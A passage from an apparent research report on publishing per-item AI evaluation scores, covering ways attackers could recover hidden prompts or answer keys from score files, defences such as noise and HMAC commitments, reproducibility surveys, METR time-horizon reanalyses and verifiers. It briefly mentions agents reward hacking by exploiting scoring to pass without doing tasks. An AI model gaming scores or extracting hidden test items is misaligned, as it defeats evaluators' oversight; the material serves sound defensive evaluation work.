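Research on similar systems gives some reason for concern. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) studies systems that report how closely a query matches each stored record, and it cites attacks that determine whether a given passage is in a document-search system's collection. The four routes below are my reasoning about what a safety team's score file would allow, not results from tests on such files.

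Hashes are the easiest place for an attacker to start. If the file contains a plain hash of each prompt, an attacker can hash every prompt in public collections, along with likely variants such as different spacing, and look for matches. An ordinary laptop can hash millions of short texts in seconds. The hashes that let licence holders restore text in *PIDS-Bench* also work for anyone with an unlicensed copy. A prompt the team wrote itself is safe only if nobody can guess it. If all the prompts ask how to make some substance, an attacker can try 10,000 substance names in 20 phrasings with just 200,000 guesses.

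If the detector is public, an attacker without hashes can run it on the same public prompts and look for matching scores. A score with 17 significant digits is nearly unique, so the precision that keeps a verifier from reporting false mismatches also helps an attacker. Rounding to two decimals leaves only 101 possible scores between 0 and 1, but two detectors together have 10,201 possible pairs, and every extra detector makes a row easier to identify.

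This route can confirm a guess, but it can't recover an unknown prompt. Razeghi and Rahimi note that attackers on face recognition systems can alter an image repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise its match score. That works because the match score measures closeness to the stored face, whereas a harm score doesn't measure closeness to the hidden prompt, and a great many different prompts would receive the same score.

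Per-question results can also reveal the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Suppose a team keeps the key secret but publishes the questions and whether a named model answered each one correctly. An attacker can run the model on the questions again and, wherever the original answer was marked correct, take the new answer as the key. If the model scored 80% on 1,000 four-option questions and repeats its original answers, the attacker learns 800 answers and can rule out one option on each of the other 200 questions. Results from more models would reveal many of the remaining answers. Some regenerated answers may differ from the originals, but contradictions between models would expose many of these errors.

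Scores reveal more when a test has only two possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong also reveals the right one. In M-GATE, the companies whose models take the test see the hidden sentences and can keep their models' verdicts. If Burkert and colleagues published a flag for every sentence in a recognisable order, a company could recover every label in the grammar test. Publishing the four counts per model and language that I suggested earlier instead would avoid this.

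An item's categories can identify it even when nothing else in the file does. If a file has one Finnish prompt about nerve agents, anyone who knows that the test includes such a prompt can find its score. Columns that reveal little separately can identify an item when combined. Ten topics, five languages and four length bands make 200 combinations, so a set of 742 items would average fewer than four per combination, and many combinations would probably have just one. Health researchers have the same problem. *Protecting Privacy of Shared Epidemiologic Data without Compromising Analysis Potential* warns that sharing individual records on a relatively small number of people risks identifying them.

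### Defences and their costs

A team can make each route harder, but nearly every change prevents outsiders from checking something.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What outsiders can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers instead of text hashes | Guessing prompts from hashes | Restore licensed text or labels from their own copies |
| Shuffled rows | Matching rows to a public dataset by position | Repeat a seeded bootstrap that used the old order |
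| Ranks instead of scores | Matching scores by rerunning a detector | Check rates at a fixed threshold |
| Coarser categories | Singling out an item | Check results for the finer categories |
| Total counts instead of correctness flags | Recovering an answer key | Compare two systems item by item |
| A noisy AUC | Reconstructing labels from the AUC | Match the true AUC exactly |

Shuffling the rows has almost no drawback if the team does it before computing the bootstrap interval and keeps each row intact, so that the detectors' scores stay paired. Random identifiers also have little drawback within a single release. The choice is harder across releases. Keeping the same identifiers lets outsiders compare a new detector with an old one on the same items, but also lets an attacker combine the columns from both files. With new identifiers, the files can't be joined by ID, though an attacker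 may still be able to match rows by distinctive scores or categories.

Ranks are enough to check the AUC and its interval. Because an item's rank depends on all the other items, it protects the item well when an attacker knows little about the rest of the test. But an attacker who already has most of the prompts can score them and work out roughly where a new one would rank. If the paper also reports a rate at one threshold, the team can add a column of verdicts for that threshold without releasing the scores.

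Coarser categories need not affect the interval either, if the file keeps a random code for each group. But unusual group sizes may still be recognisable, so the team should check those too.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives a formal limit on what a result can reveal about one record. A method satisfies it if changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Encrypting the calculation would not provide this protection, because the published result can itself reveal information about a record.

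Adding noise to every row is a poor option for a score file because each row needs so much of it. Razeghi and Rahimi prove that the resulting change in the AUC is at most proportional to the size of the noise, under a smoothness assumption about the scores. Their formula for the amount of noise also includes δ, a small allowance for exceptions to the limit set by ε. For detector scores between 0 and 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 4.9, nearly five times the range of the scores.

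Adding noise to a summary does less damage because each record has only a small effect on the summary. Stoddard and colleagues developed a differentially private ROC curve and tested it on 558 text messages and 684 tweets. At ε = 1, the median area between the true and noisy curves was 0.023 for the messages and 0.055 for the tweets. At ε = 0.1, the medians were 0.092 and 0.203. Errors of this size could easily hide the 0.026 difference between the two best deception probes in Bajwa and Poesio's study.

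*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) builds each curve from noisy counts of positive and negative items in each score range. With about 100 points per class, the error in the area under the curve was often close to 0.001, and it stayed low at ε = 1 or less. The paper's bound on the error grows as either class gets smaller, so a team with only a few dozen harmful items should not expect the same accuracy. Privacy loss also adds up, so ten noisy results from the same items, each with ε = 1, give a total ε of 10.

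A team that needs only the AUC can use the methods in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which protect the labels and treat the scores as public. This fits a release whose licence covers only the labels. One method adds noise to the sum of the positive items' ranks. For 742 items split evenly between the two classes, with public class sizes and ε = 1, I calculate that this noise would give the AUC an error with a standard deviation of about 0.008. That may be accurate enough to compare two quite different detectors. But if the paper being reproduced printed the true AUC to three decimals, the noisy AUC would round to the same value only about 9% of the time, so an arithmetic verifier would usually fail.

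Another of their methods flips some of the labels at random. At ε = 1, each label has a 27% chance of being flipped, which pulls the AUC toward 0.5. With equal classes, an AUC of 0.875 becomes about 0.673 on average. Since the flipping probability is public, anyone can correct for this:

```
corrected AUC = (noisy AUC − 0.269) / 0.462
```

On 458,407 advertising records, the corrected AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0022. With ten times as many records, the standard deviation was smaller by a factor of about √10. By the same rule, 742 items would give a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, much larger than that from adding noise to the rank sum.

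Flipping labels helps reproducibility because the team can publish the scores beside the flipped labels, which lets outsiders recompute the corrected AUC exactly. They still can't check the AUC computed from the true labels. Although the team would normally publish the random seed for a bootstrap, it must keep the seed for the flips secret because anyone with that seed could undo them.

### Committing to hidden values

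A team may prefer to withhold the labels for now and prove later that it did not change them. Publishing a plain hash of each label does not hide the labels when there are only a few possible values, because anyone can hash "harmful" and "benign" and compare the results with the published column. Adding the item's identifier before hashing makes every hash different, but still leaves only two values to try per row. A four-option answer takes at most four guesses, and a score from 0 to 1 with two decimals takes at most 101.

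Zhu and Chang avoid this by using a keyed hash called HMAC. For each hidden value, the team generates a nonce, a random secret of 32 bytes, and uses it as the key:

```
commitment = HMAC-SHA256(key = nonce, message = tag + length of value + value)
```

The tag identifies the type of value, and the length shows where the value begins and ends. An outsider who suspects the label is "harmful" can't test the guess without the nonce, and there are far too many possible nonces to try. The team publishes the commitment and stores the value and nonce in an encrypted file.

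To open the commitment, the team gives an auditor the value and the nonce. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published string:

```python
import hashlib, hmac, secrets

def commit(nonce, tag, value):
    data = value.encode("utf-8")
    message = tag.encode("utf-8") + len(data).to_bytes(8, "big") + data
    return hmac.new(nonce, message, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()

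# Before release: the team publishes only the commitment
nonce = secrets.token_bytes(32)
published = commit(nonce, "label:r001", "harmful")

# Later: the auditor receives the nonce and the label
assert hmac.compare_digest(commit(nonce, "label:r001", "harmful"), published)
```

I included the item's identifier in the tag so the team can't move a commitment to another row unnoticed. Each value needs its own nonce, because if one nonce covered the whole file, opening one row would let the auditor test guesses for all the others. The nonces also have to be unpredictable. Zhu and Chang used fixed test nonces when they converted their old records, but switched to fresh random ones for their new experiment.

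Outsiders can't calculate an AUC from commitments until someone opens them. When Zhu and Chang withheld all the private openings in their new experiment, their verifier correctly returned "inconclusive" for the economic claims. Opening a sample can still be useful. If 5% of a large file's labels are wrong, an auditor who opens 50 random rows, with their prompts, has a 92% chance of drawing at least one wrong label. The auditor then has to recognise the mistake, because a commitment fixes a label whether or not it is correct.

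### Attack the file before releasing it

The team can test its defences by asking a colleague who did not build the file to link its rows back to the prompts. The colleague should have only what an outsider would have, meaning the release, the paper, public prompt collections and any public models. The attempt should cover each route that applies:

1. Hash the public prompts, including variants with different spacing and templates, and search the file for matches.
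2. Run the public detectors on those prompts and look for rows with similar scores across all the detectors.
3. Regenerate the models' answers and combine them with any correctness flags to recover the key.
4. Count the rows for every combination of category, language, group size and other descriptive columns, and look for combinations with only one or two.
5. If the labels are secret, check how many labellings fit all the published figures.

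The team has the private list that connects rows to prompts, so it can mark each proposed link as right or wrong. It should compare the number of correct links with the number expected from random guessing. For a hidden test set, a few links to old public questions may be acceptable, but a link that reveals a working attack on a deployed system should stop the release.

After fixing a leak, the team should rerun both the linking test and the arithmetic verifier, since a fix can make a published figure impossible to recompute. A clean result on the linking test applies only to the prompt collections and models the colleague tried. The team can't recall a file once people have copied it, so before adding a new detector's scores for the same items, it should repeat the linking test on the old and new files together.

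## How often outsiders can recompute results, and what reanalysis has changed

Only teams that publish per-item scores have to balance protecting their prompts against letting outsiders check their arithmetic. Two surveys from 2026 suggest that outsiders often get much less than per-item scores. Neither survey was designed to study safety evaluations, although one includes some.

### Claims about compressed models

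Developers often store a language model's weights with less numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They then tell users that the compressed model performs about as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined whether a reader could check such claims.

Singh searched papers on compression methods, official model cards, and documentation from companies that make software for running models. A claim qualified if the prose or a table caption used wording from a list fixed in advance to describe the compressed model as equal or nearly equal to the original. Singh audited all 17 qualifying claims but later dropped one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

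None of the remaining 16 sources released per-item outputs for the tasks behind its claim. Three released them for other tasks, and 13 released none. Storage cost is unlikely to be the reason, because the outputs for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes.

Without those outputs, a reader can't test whether two models are equivalent, because average scores don't show how often the models disagree. Singh's own experiment compared two methods of compressing one model, using five versions made with each method and the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 74.28% for the first method and 73.70% for the second. On average, only the first method's version was right on 9.12% of problems, and only the second's was right on 8.54%. The versions therefore disagreed on 17.66% of problems, although their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points.

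An equivalence test asks whether the true difference in accuracy is smaller than some margin, such as two percentage points. The more the models disagree, the more items the test needs:

```
items needed = (2.4865 / margin)² × disagreement rate
```

The constant gives the test an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the models are equally accurate, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming it. With a margin of 0.02 and a disagreement rate of 0.1766, the test needs 2,730 items, nearly three times as many as Singh ran.

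Someone with only the two accuracies could not do this calculation. The disagreement rate could be as low as 0.58%, if the same model was right every time they differed, or as high as 52.02%, if the models never failed the same problem. Across that range, the formula gives a required sample of anywhere from 90 to about 8,000 items. With per-item results, the reader can count the disagreements.

Singh had to estimate the disagreement rates for the audited claims from similar public comparisons. Five of the 16 sources reported too little for even an estimate. Two of those five are among the most cited in the field and presented their main evidence only as a chart. Singh estimates that ten of the other 11 tested enough items for a two-point margin, while the result for the last one depends on the assumed disagreement rate. Singh calls none of the claims false, and they may well be true, but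 readers have to trust the evaluators.

Some organisations publish per-item results, and Singh used them to build 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median disagreement rate was 5.4 times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models got different questions right. The same thing could easily happen in a safety test. A chatbot and its compressed version might both refuse 95% of harmful requests but fail on different ones, and a developer who saw only the averages would not know that the compressed version complied with some requests the original refused.

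Most of the public comparisons also involved too few items to show whether the compressed model performed as well as the original. Singh could neither confirm that the two were equivalent within two points nor detect a difference in 69% of the comparisons from an older community leaderboard and 78% of those from one company's more recent releases. In some leaderboard comparisons, the two models had answered different sets of questions, which nobody could have known from their average scores alone.

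A new program recalculated ten of the comparisons in Singh's own analysis and matched all 262 values it checked. The review also found that two faults had silently excluded many usable comparisons, which checking the arithmetic alone would have missed. Fixing the faults increased the number of comparisons by 44% but did not change the audit's main results.

Singh acknowledges that 16 sources from three chosen groups can't show how common the problem is across AI research. The search rule also missed claims that developers make only by placing two scores side by side. Language-model agents extracted the details of each claim, and Singh resolved their disagreements without a second human reviewer. These limits don't weaken the basic finding about the 16 sources, which anyone can check by looking for the missing files.

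### Results without their settings

The second survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is much larger but measures something different, namely which settings are reported alongside public evaluation results. In June 2026 its database contained about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

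For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings were the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the maximum length from 95.6%. Tests of AI agents also needed a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, and none included both.

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators did. The database had both a developer report and a third-party report for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The third parties filled in 16.6% of the required fields on average, and the developers filled in none.

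By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* page reported that 78% of 134,652 combinations left at least one setting undisclosed. The change from the paper's figures may not reflect better reporting. The database had grown to more than two and a half times its earlier size, and the new entries may have come from sources with fuller records. The website may also count settings differently from the paper.

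Both percentages could overstate how much evaluators leave out. Some entries come from copies of leaderboards, which may omit a temperature setting that the evaluator published in a paper. A reader who starts from the leaderboard still lacks the setting, but a link to the paper would fix that without a new disclosure.

Neither percentage measures how often someone can recompute a result from saved scores, because a team can publish every per-item score without reporting the temperature, or report every setting but publish only the average score.

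Missing settings make disagreements between evaluators hard to explain. Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in the June database had reports from more than one party. Different organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The cause might be a different prompt or sampling setting, or an error. Per-item scores from both organisations would at least show whether the difference came from a few questions or from nearly all of them.

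Reuel and colleagues give separate figures for safety benchmarks only on who published the results. The developer was the sole source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. Independent reporting therefore seems more common in safety than elsewhere. But the database contains only public results, so it excludes developers' confidential pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. The two surveys are good evidence that incomplete records are common in AI evaluation generally, but they don't provide a rate for safety evaluations.

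### METR's public runs and private tasks

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, partly to assess the risks of them acting autonomously. It keeps most of its test tasks private but publishes the results of individual runs, which several outsiders have used to recalculate its best-known measure.

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. It gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code. The version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and the text and solutions are public for 34 of them, or about 15%.

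Nobody needs to read a task to calculate a time horizon. METR records whether each attempt passed or failed and fits a curve to the results:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so the data must include each task's family. With those columns, anyone can refit the curve or fit a different one.

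In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting code, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Writing a new program from the formula, instead of rerunning the old code, would have avoided the mistake.

The correction prompted METR to test other choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Reasonable alternative curves lowered that figure by up to 35%. The horizon also fell to nine hours when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, even though this improved its record. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. No task in the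 suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to constrain the curve.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed 0% to 50%.

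High scores on public tasks can mean that a model has seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that Opus 4.6 was probably just good at this kind of work and that a handful of tasks could change the result a lot. Outsiders can find the 40% drop from the run data, but they can't use those data to decide between these explanations.

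Human completion times are another weak point. METR usually averages the times of the people who completed a task, but if nobody did, a researcher estimates the time. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the true value. The equivalent range for researchers' estimates was a factor of four. Allowing for this noise could reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon by a further 25 to 40%, though METR describes this range as very uncertain.

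### What outsiders found in METR's data

Outsiders have questioned METR's difficulty curve, the trend over time and the figures for how long tasks take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as human time increases. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, then rose again for longer tasks. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

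*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a different model, borrowed from educational testing, that gives each task its own difficulty. Four descriptions of progress fit the data about equally well, including steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. AI models reach a 50% horizon of one month around September 2028 under steady growth, but around November 2027 under one of the accelerating versions. A date predicted from METR's data therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth pattern, which the data don't determine.

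The same author argued that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which AI models succeed 80% of the time, were about ten times too long. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the author's statistical model gave about five. But according to the discussion below the post, a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons roughly twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

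The statistician suspected that the researchers' estimates of human time were the cause. If a researcher guesses that a ten-hour task takes one hour, the task looks extremely hard for its length. The author's model treated these guesses like measured times, so bad guesses may have shown up as real differences in difficulty. METR's public file has a column that separates estimated from measured times, but the statistician admitted that its name is not very clear, and the author had used the data mostly as they were. A short description of each column might have prevented the disagreement.

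*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post from late November, focused on the human times. Counting people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double as new generations of models appear, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

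The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because many errors cancel out. If every human time were 2.3 times too short, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the ratio between an old model and a new one would not change. The doubling time also stayed the same when METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite. Combining the new horizons with the old estimates for the earliest models gave 196 days, as before.

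An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The public data were not enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for more. The Bayesian analysis makes a similar complaint, that the public file gave one average time per task and not each person's time. METR could publish both kinds of information for its private tasks without revealing what the tasks were.

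*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest horizons, from METR's November evaluations of public models. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228-task suite. Fithian's corrections and those in the Bayesian analysis were based on earlier results, so they don't automatically apply to the November horizons, which need a separate check. An outsider would need the results of the individual runs and the human times to recompute them.

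### A ranking that depends on the mix of tasks

Time horizons are calculated from pass-or-fail results, but outsiders can also use saved detector scores to answer questions that the original team never asked. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reanalysed public files from LM-Polygraph, a benchmark of methods for predicting when a language model's answer is wrong. The files contain 11,019 answers from one model, Stable LM 2 12B, to four sets of questions, and each answer has scores from 35 methods. Comparing these methods is similar to comparing safety detectors, except that they predict wrong answers instead of detecting harmful requests.

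The question was whether one method would still have the higher AUROC if the four sets made up different shares of the total. A method can have the higher AUROC on every set and still have the lower one on a mixture of them, because the AUROC of a mixture also depends on comparisons between items from different sets.

Suppose method A correctly orders every pair of one right and one wrong answer within each of two sets, but scores everything in the second set higher than anything in the first. Method B orders 80% of pairs correctly, whichever sets the answers come from. If the sets are the same size and each has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, half of all pairs fall within a set and half span the two. A orders all the within-set pairs correctly but only half of the others, so its AUROC on the combined data is 0.75. B's is 0.80, which is higher, although on each set alone A's AUROC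 is 1 and B's is 0.80. If the first set made up only 10% of the total, A's combined AUROC would be 0.91, higher than B's.

Movahhedrad and colleagues compared all 595 pairs of the 35 methods to find out whether this happens with real scores. They first used hashes of the questions to split the answers into 5,605 for discovery and 5,414 for confirmation. They kept identical questions and questions about the same story in the same set, so that near-copies would not appear in both. They fixed the pairs, labels and split before computing any comparisons, though they had already looked at the file format and some example prompts.

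In 238 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four question sets in the discovery data. In 62 of those pairs, the order reversed for some mixture. When the researchers applied each pair's reversing mixture to the confirmation data, 55 of the 62 reversals appeared again. A new search of the confirmation data found 66 reversals among 239 such pairs. These counts come from one model's answers and from methods that are often closely related, so they don't show how common reversals are in general.

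When the researchers put each method's scores on a common scale across the question sets, using ranks from the discovery data, all 66 reversals disappeared. The methods still differed in how well they did on each set, but the topic alone no longer made their scores higher on some sets. The researchers disclose that they added this step after seeing the main results.

A comparison of two safety detectors could have the same problem. The test set might contain equal numbers of requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, while a real service receives hardly any about weapons. If the score receipt has a column of broad categories, outsiders can recompute both AUCs for the mix they expect and see whether the detectors' ranking changes.

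The LM-Polygraph files did not include the original code for running the model or identify which revision of the model had produced the answers, so the researchers could not rerun the model under the original conditions. The release also did not include a second model of the same kind, so they could not check whether the reversals were specific to Stable LM 2.

### Where the scores were not enough

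Those files did include the model's answers, which changed how much the reversals mean. Movahhedrad and colleagues used the answers to work out how LM-Polygraph had labeled them correct or incorrect, and reproduced every label. For the 2,000 questions about stories, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored answer exactly, so a difference in capitalization or an extra "the" made it wrong.

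A more lenient marking rule changed 676 of those 2,000 labels, compared with 42 of the 9,019 labels for the other three sets. The researchers then checked the 62 reversals under the released labels, the lenient labels, and labels based on an automatic measure of text agreement. Only 13 persisted in the confirmation data under all three kinds of labels. In one comparison, the method that trailed by 0.123 under the released labels led by 0.216 under the lenient ones. Someone with only the scores and the released labels would have found the reversals but could not have discovered that most of them depended on how strictly the benchmark marked answers.

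Singh found an even larger effect of this kind. Changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same outputs of one uncompressed model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. That difference is much larger than any effect of compression in the study. As with Verma's three marking rules, an outsider would need the model's outputs to discover it.

METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring system to pass without doing the task properly. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score. Outsiders who refit the curve start from the scores after those decisions. To judge whether a pass was legitimate, they would have to read the transcript, which would usually reveal the private task.

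Sometimes the scores and the answer key are enough for a reanalysis. In the OpenEval analysis described earlier, the scores alone revealed the clusters of animal questions, but the researchers needed the key to match each cluster to a correct answer.

A team that can't release text can still let outsiders test some of its decisions. METR could flag every run whose score its reviewers changed and publish both scores. Anyone could then refit the time horizons with each set of scores and see how much they depend on the reviewers' judgement, without learning anything about the tasks. Similarly, a team that has marked its answers under two rules can publish both sets of labels. If a detector's lead disappears under the second rule, readers will know to check the marking before trusting the ranking.

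## Errors and omissions that a recomputation check catches or misses

Reanalyses of published files turn up mistakes, but they don't show how many a check would miss, because nobody knows how many the files contain. Zhu and Chang tested their ClaimReceipt verifier more directly by planting faults in records of simulated trades and counting how many it caught.

### Planted faults in a simulated hotel market

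Zhu and Chang took 1,392 records from an earlier study of their own. Each record describes an AI or scripted seller offering a hotel package to a simulated buyer. The buyer has private values for the parts of the package, and a program uses these to calculate how much each side gains.

In 600 of the records, the seller was a script. The verifier replayed these from the script's pricing policy through to the final gains, and every one matched exactly. The other 792 records came from experiments with language-model sellers. For these, the verifier started from the recorded offer, and the buyer's choice and the economic results matched every time. In 210 of the 792, the offer came from a fixed menu, so the verifier could replay that step too.

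The verifier also checks whether the experiment supports the comparison drawn from it. In one batch of 270 records, sellers with a guardrail made offers in a different format from sellers without one, so the format could have caused any difference between them. The verifier marked the comparison invalid, although the arithmetic was correct. In another batch, the guardrail's estimated effect was +37.6, but the interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, and the verifier returned "inconclusive." The verifier's results matched all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit. Zhu and Chang point out that a trivial rule could match five verdicts, so the agreement shows only that they automated the audit faithfully.

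They then planted 11 faults and made eight harmless changes. The faults included switching to another version of the scoring program, counting repeated runs as separate buyers, reporting only some of the results, and recording a guardrail as active when there was no trace of it acting. The harmless changes included reordering fields and delivering the same record twice. The verifier caught all 11 faults and raised no false alarms on the harmless changes.

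Zhu and Chang designed the faults and set the expected answers beforehand, so their test checks whether the program follows its specification and is weak evidence about mistakes in real studies. Even if the 11 faults had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with a verifier that misses up to 24% of real faults.

They also worked out which of 12 claims about the market each kind of evidence determines. A kind of evidence determines a claim if the claim is either true in all possible runs that leave the same evidence or false in all of them.

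| Evidence kept | Claims determined | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final results | 0 of 12 | The inputs behind the results |
| Transcript and final results | 0 of 12 | The buyer's private values, the choice rule and the list of planned runs |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 | The inputs each claim needs |
| Full transaction record, with private values opened | 6 of 12 | Whether guardrails acted, and anything about the experiment as a whole |
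| All ClaimReceipt fields | 12 of 12 | None for these claims |

The transcript scored zero because it contains everything the two sides said but not the buyer's private values, which are needed to calculate the buyer's gain. The full score in the last row is less impressive because Zhu and Chang designed the fields for these 12 claims. None of the 13 groups of fields was redundant, since removing any one of them left at least one claim undetermined.

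### A list of runs fixed in advance

Zhu and Chang could not use the historical records to detect missing runs, because they had reconstructed the lists of planned runs afterwards. They therefore ran a new experiment of 30 trades, in which each of 15 buyers met one seller with guardrails and one without.

Before calling the model, they signed a list of all 30 planned runs along with the analysis plan, and had an outside timestamping service record the list's hash. Five milliseconds after the timestamp, they issued the first of 30 tickets, one for each run. Each run had to end with a signed record, whether or not the buyer accepted, and each record contained a hash linking it to the previous one. The buyers accepted 24 offers and rejected six.

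Zhu and Chang then removed the last record. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain because no later record pointed to the missing one, so a check of the hashes alone would have passed. The verifier found the gap by comparing the records with the list. It reported coverage as inconclusive and did not approve even a descriptive summary of the results. "Inconclusive" is the right verdict because a missing record could mean a crash or a concealed result.

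In a separate test, Zhu and Chang kept all 30 records but withheld the private evidence. The verifier could still confirm that every run had ended and that both conditions followed the same protocol. It could not determine whether the six economic claims or the two guardrail claims held, as they had predicted in writing before the test. The public records included the seller's profit, but the verifier did not accept that figure without the private values needed to check the buyer's decision.

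Teams with hidden test sets can publish a list of runs under arbitrary identifiers and let outsiders check that none is missing, without releasing any prompts. The extra work added only 0.021% to the time the model took, and each trade needed 9.9 kilobytes of storage. At that size, records for the 225,964 finished evaluations in Uchibeke's bank contest would need about 2.2 gigabytes.

The experiment has serious limits. It used one hotel market and one small model, and the historical records came mainly from the same model family. One operator held every key, so the separate signatures for the plan, the tickets and the records did not come from independent parties. The specification may also be hard for others to apply. Zhu and Chang asked an outside language model to predict the verifier's verdicts from the specification, but it ran out of space before answering. In a later attempt that departed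 from their plan, it matched the verifier on only three of 11 items. Most of its errors were about whether a fault came before or after the commitment, which the specification did not state explicitly. Because they tested only one outside model, they could not tell whether the errors came mainly from the specification or from the model.

### What escapes a committed list

A list of runs committed to in advance exposes omissions only among the runs on it. A team can run the whole experiment privately first and then commit to the set-up that worked best. A lucky result will probably not repeat in the committed run, but a prompt tuned to the test items will keep its advantage. The team can also commit to several lists and later disclose only one, or leave the hardest items off the list.

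A public registry would make it harder to hide extra lists, but it would not reveal private practice runs. Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that a plan also does not show that the reported numbers came from carrying it out. Zhu and Chang include a warning with every pass that it applies only within the committed runs.

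The Discovery Certification Protocol, from *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an AI research agent could have reached its result without its experiments. Fresh agents receive the same starting information but no experimental feedback, and the audit records whether any of them matches the original result. The protocol also limits the benefit of starting many audits and reporting the best. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if nobody finishes it, and a ledger keeps every attempt, including timeouts and invalid outputs.

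The protocol separates producing evidence from checking it. Task-specific programs run the agents and write the records. A shared verifier then reads the finished records offline and applies rules fixed in advance. In one audit on speeding up a database, collecting the evidence took 504 model sessions and cost $61.13, but anyone can repeat the decision without calling a model. The verifier also reports when it can't reach a decision. In an audit using yacht data, a protected observation changed during one check, so the verifier marked that check incomplete.

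This separation makes the decision easy to repeat, but the verifier still has to trust that the records describe real runs. A formal audit would need an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the hidden test and countersign the result. Ning and colleagues collected and checked all the evidence themselves, so they mark every decision as having no formal certificate.

### Failures that leave the arithmetic intact

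Even a complete and correctly calculated score receipt can support a false conclusion. The table lists seven ways this can happen.

| Failure | Why the figures still match | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scores | The team calculated its figures from the invented file | Rerunning some of the items |
| Dropped runs | The remaining rows are consistent | A list of runs committed beforehand |
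| Metric or subset chosen after seeing the results | The figure is correct for that choice | A committed analysis plan |
| Wrong labels | The verifier reads the labels from the file | Reading the items |
| Faulty judge or scoring program | The verifier reads the scores from the file | Rescoring the outputs |
| Different model | The model's name is only text in the file | A rerun, or proof of which model ran |
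| Tasks solved by cheating | Cheating and real success both count as a pass | Reading the transcripts |

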